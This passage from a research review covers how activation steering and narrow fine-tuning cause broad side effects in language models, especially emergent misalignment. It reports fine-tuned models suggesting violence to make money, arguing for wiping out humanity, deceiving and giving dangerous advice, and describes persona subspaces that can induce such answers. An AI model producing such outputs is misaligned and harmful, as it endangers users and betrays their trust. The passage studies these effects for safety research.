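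Braun also found that different styles of training prompt gave directions that pointed different ways but worked about equally well. One behaviour may therefore have several directions, each with different side effects. Siu and colleagues saw this when they steered Llama-3.1-8B to invent fewer facts. One method also made the model contradict the text it was given less, while another made it do so more. A side effect found with one direction is therefore only weak evidence that two behaviours are inseparable. The subspaces found in small recurrent networks also show that a better choice of directions can separate functions that first appear mixed.

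Judge error matters most for the broad claims about 67 behaviours. In Ong and colleagues' study, a second language model's scores correlated closely with the first judge's (0.93), but two models can make the same mistake. When one of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, agreement with the judge met the study's standard for only four behaviours.

Some of Siu and colleagues' evidence avoids this problem because it comes from questions with fixed answers, which no judge had to interpret. Steering against refusal lowered scores on simple moral dilemmas by up to 26%. Steering against made-up answers shifted models' agreement with political statements by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model. Reasoning scores hardly changed, so steering doesn't affect everything equally.

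The researchers also tried steering only when a prompt resembled the kind they wanted to affect. This usually reduced entanglement but did not eliminate it. It worked poorly for bias, because prompts about bias looked so much like ordinary ones that the steering switched on when it shouldn't have. The researchers suggest that superposition may cause the remaining side effects, since overlapping features would move together, but they did not test this.

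### Training on one narrow task

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, can have even wider side effects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for wiping out humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

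*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley's group fine-tuned a model on flawed code and judged 20% of its answers to eight selected questions to be misaligned, and 6% of its answers to 48 questions they had fixed in advance. When they fine-tuned the model on the same code but presented it as material for a security course, the misalignment largely disappeared. This suggests that the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

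The contrast has not appeared in every model. Nadaf repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-14B and found misaligned answers in 1.8% to 5.2% of cases after training on insecure code, and in 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. Other training data have stronger effects. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports rates of 17% to 35% across several models and subjects, while models trained on well-behaved answers rarely gave misaligned ones.

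Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, made the most systematic comparison. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data, since a model trained to give bad medical advice shows nothing surprising by giving more of it. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. They measured each change as a share of the possible increase:

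shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

A rise from 60% to 80% therefore counts as 0.5, the same as a rise from 0% to 50%. The average shift ranged from 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B. It was close to zero in the control models, so training on those prompts alone was not enough to cause the effect.

Both extremes are hard to interpret. Ministral also lost nearly 7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes. The training method adjusted the attention weights in only 16 of Qwen3.8-27B's 64 layers, which may be why that model changed so little. The researchers trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so they could not tell how much the results vary between training runs.

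A single misalignment rate can miss much of what fine-tuning changes. Training on insecure code had broad but uneven effects on the eight models. They gave essentially no misaligned answers to Betley's original eight questions, but their average shift in discrimination was 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours.

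### Explanations of the spread

Researchers disagree about why such narrow training affects behaviour outside the task. One explanation is that the examples act as evidence about what kind of author is writing, and training strengthens a general "persona" that affects every subject. Another is that the weight changes that help with the narrow task also happen to alter unrelated behaviour.

Nadaf looked for a persona in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, the difference in the model's activity reflected the description of the speaker. The differences for four unrelated topics occupied overlapping subspaces.

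Removing this subspace from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, whereas adding a random direction produced none. This is good evidence that the subspace can cause broad misalignment in this model.

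But Nadaf did not remove the broad behaviour without also removing the narrow one. The model stopped giving the bad advice it was trained to give, and its score for that task fell from 0.90 to 0. The two results are not independent, because the same scale measured both, and anything that makes all answers harmless will also remove harmful advice. Timing also mattered, since removing the subspace after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. Other parts of the model may have been producing the rest by then. All these results come from one model.

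The features described in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* partly fit the persona account. Fine-tuning strengthened features linked to sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened those linked to refusal and empathy. But most of the features with the largest changes had no obvious connection to alignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) doubts that explanations based on manipulating internal activity will generalise beyond the datasets used to develop them, and instead studies how similarly the original model represents different data.

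### Predicting dependent changes

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that they could partly predict how aligned a model's answers to test questions would be after fine-tuning from its activity on those questions beforehand. Fine-tuning also shifted activity in similar ways on training and test prompts. Among runs that learned the narrow task well, no training schedule they tried kept the model better aligned elsewhere without making it worse at the task.

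Modulation can therefore be predictable even when it isn't independent. In the two-number example, steering towards A always changes B, but a researcher who knows how later layers read the stream can calculate by how much. She can also cancel this side effect. Adding (1, 1) raises B by 1.5 and leaves A unchanged, because A depends on the difference between the numbers.

Doing the same in a language model would require much better forecasts. Current forecasts get the sign wrong for a fifth to a third of the side effects they flag, and a correction with the wrong sign makes the side effect larger. Cancelling an effect on one behaviour may also disturb others that nobody measured. For now, forecasts are more useful for deciding which behaviours to test after steering than which tests to skip.
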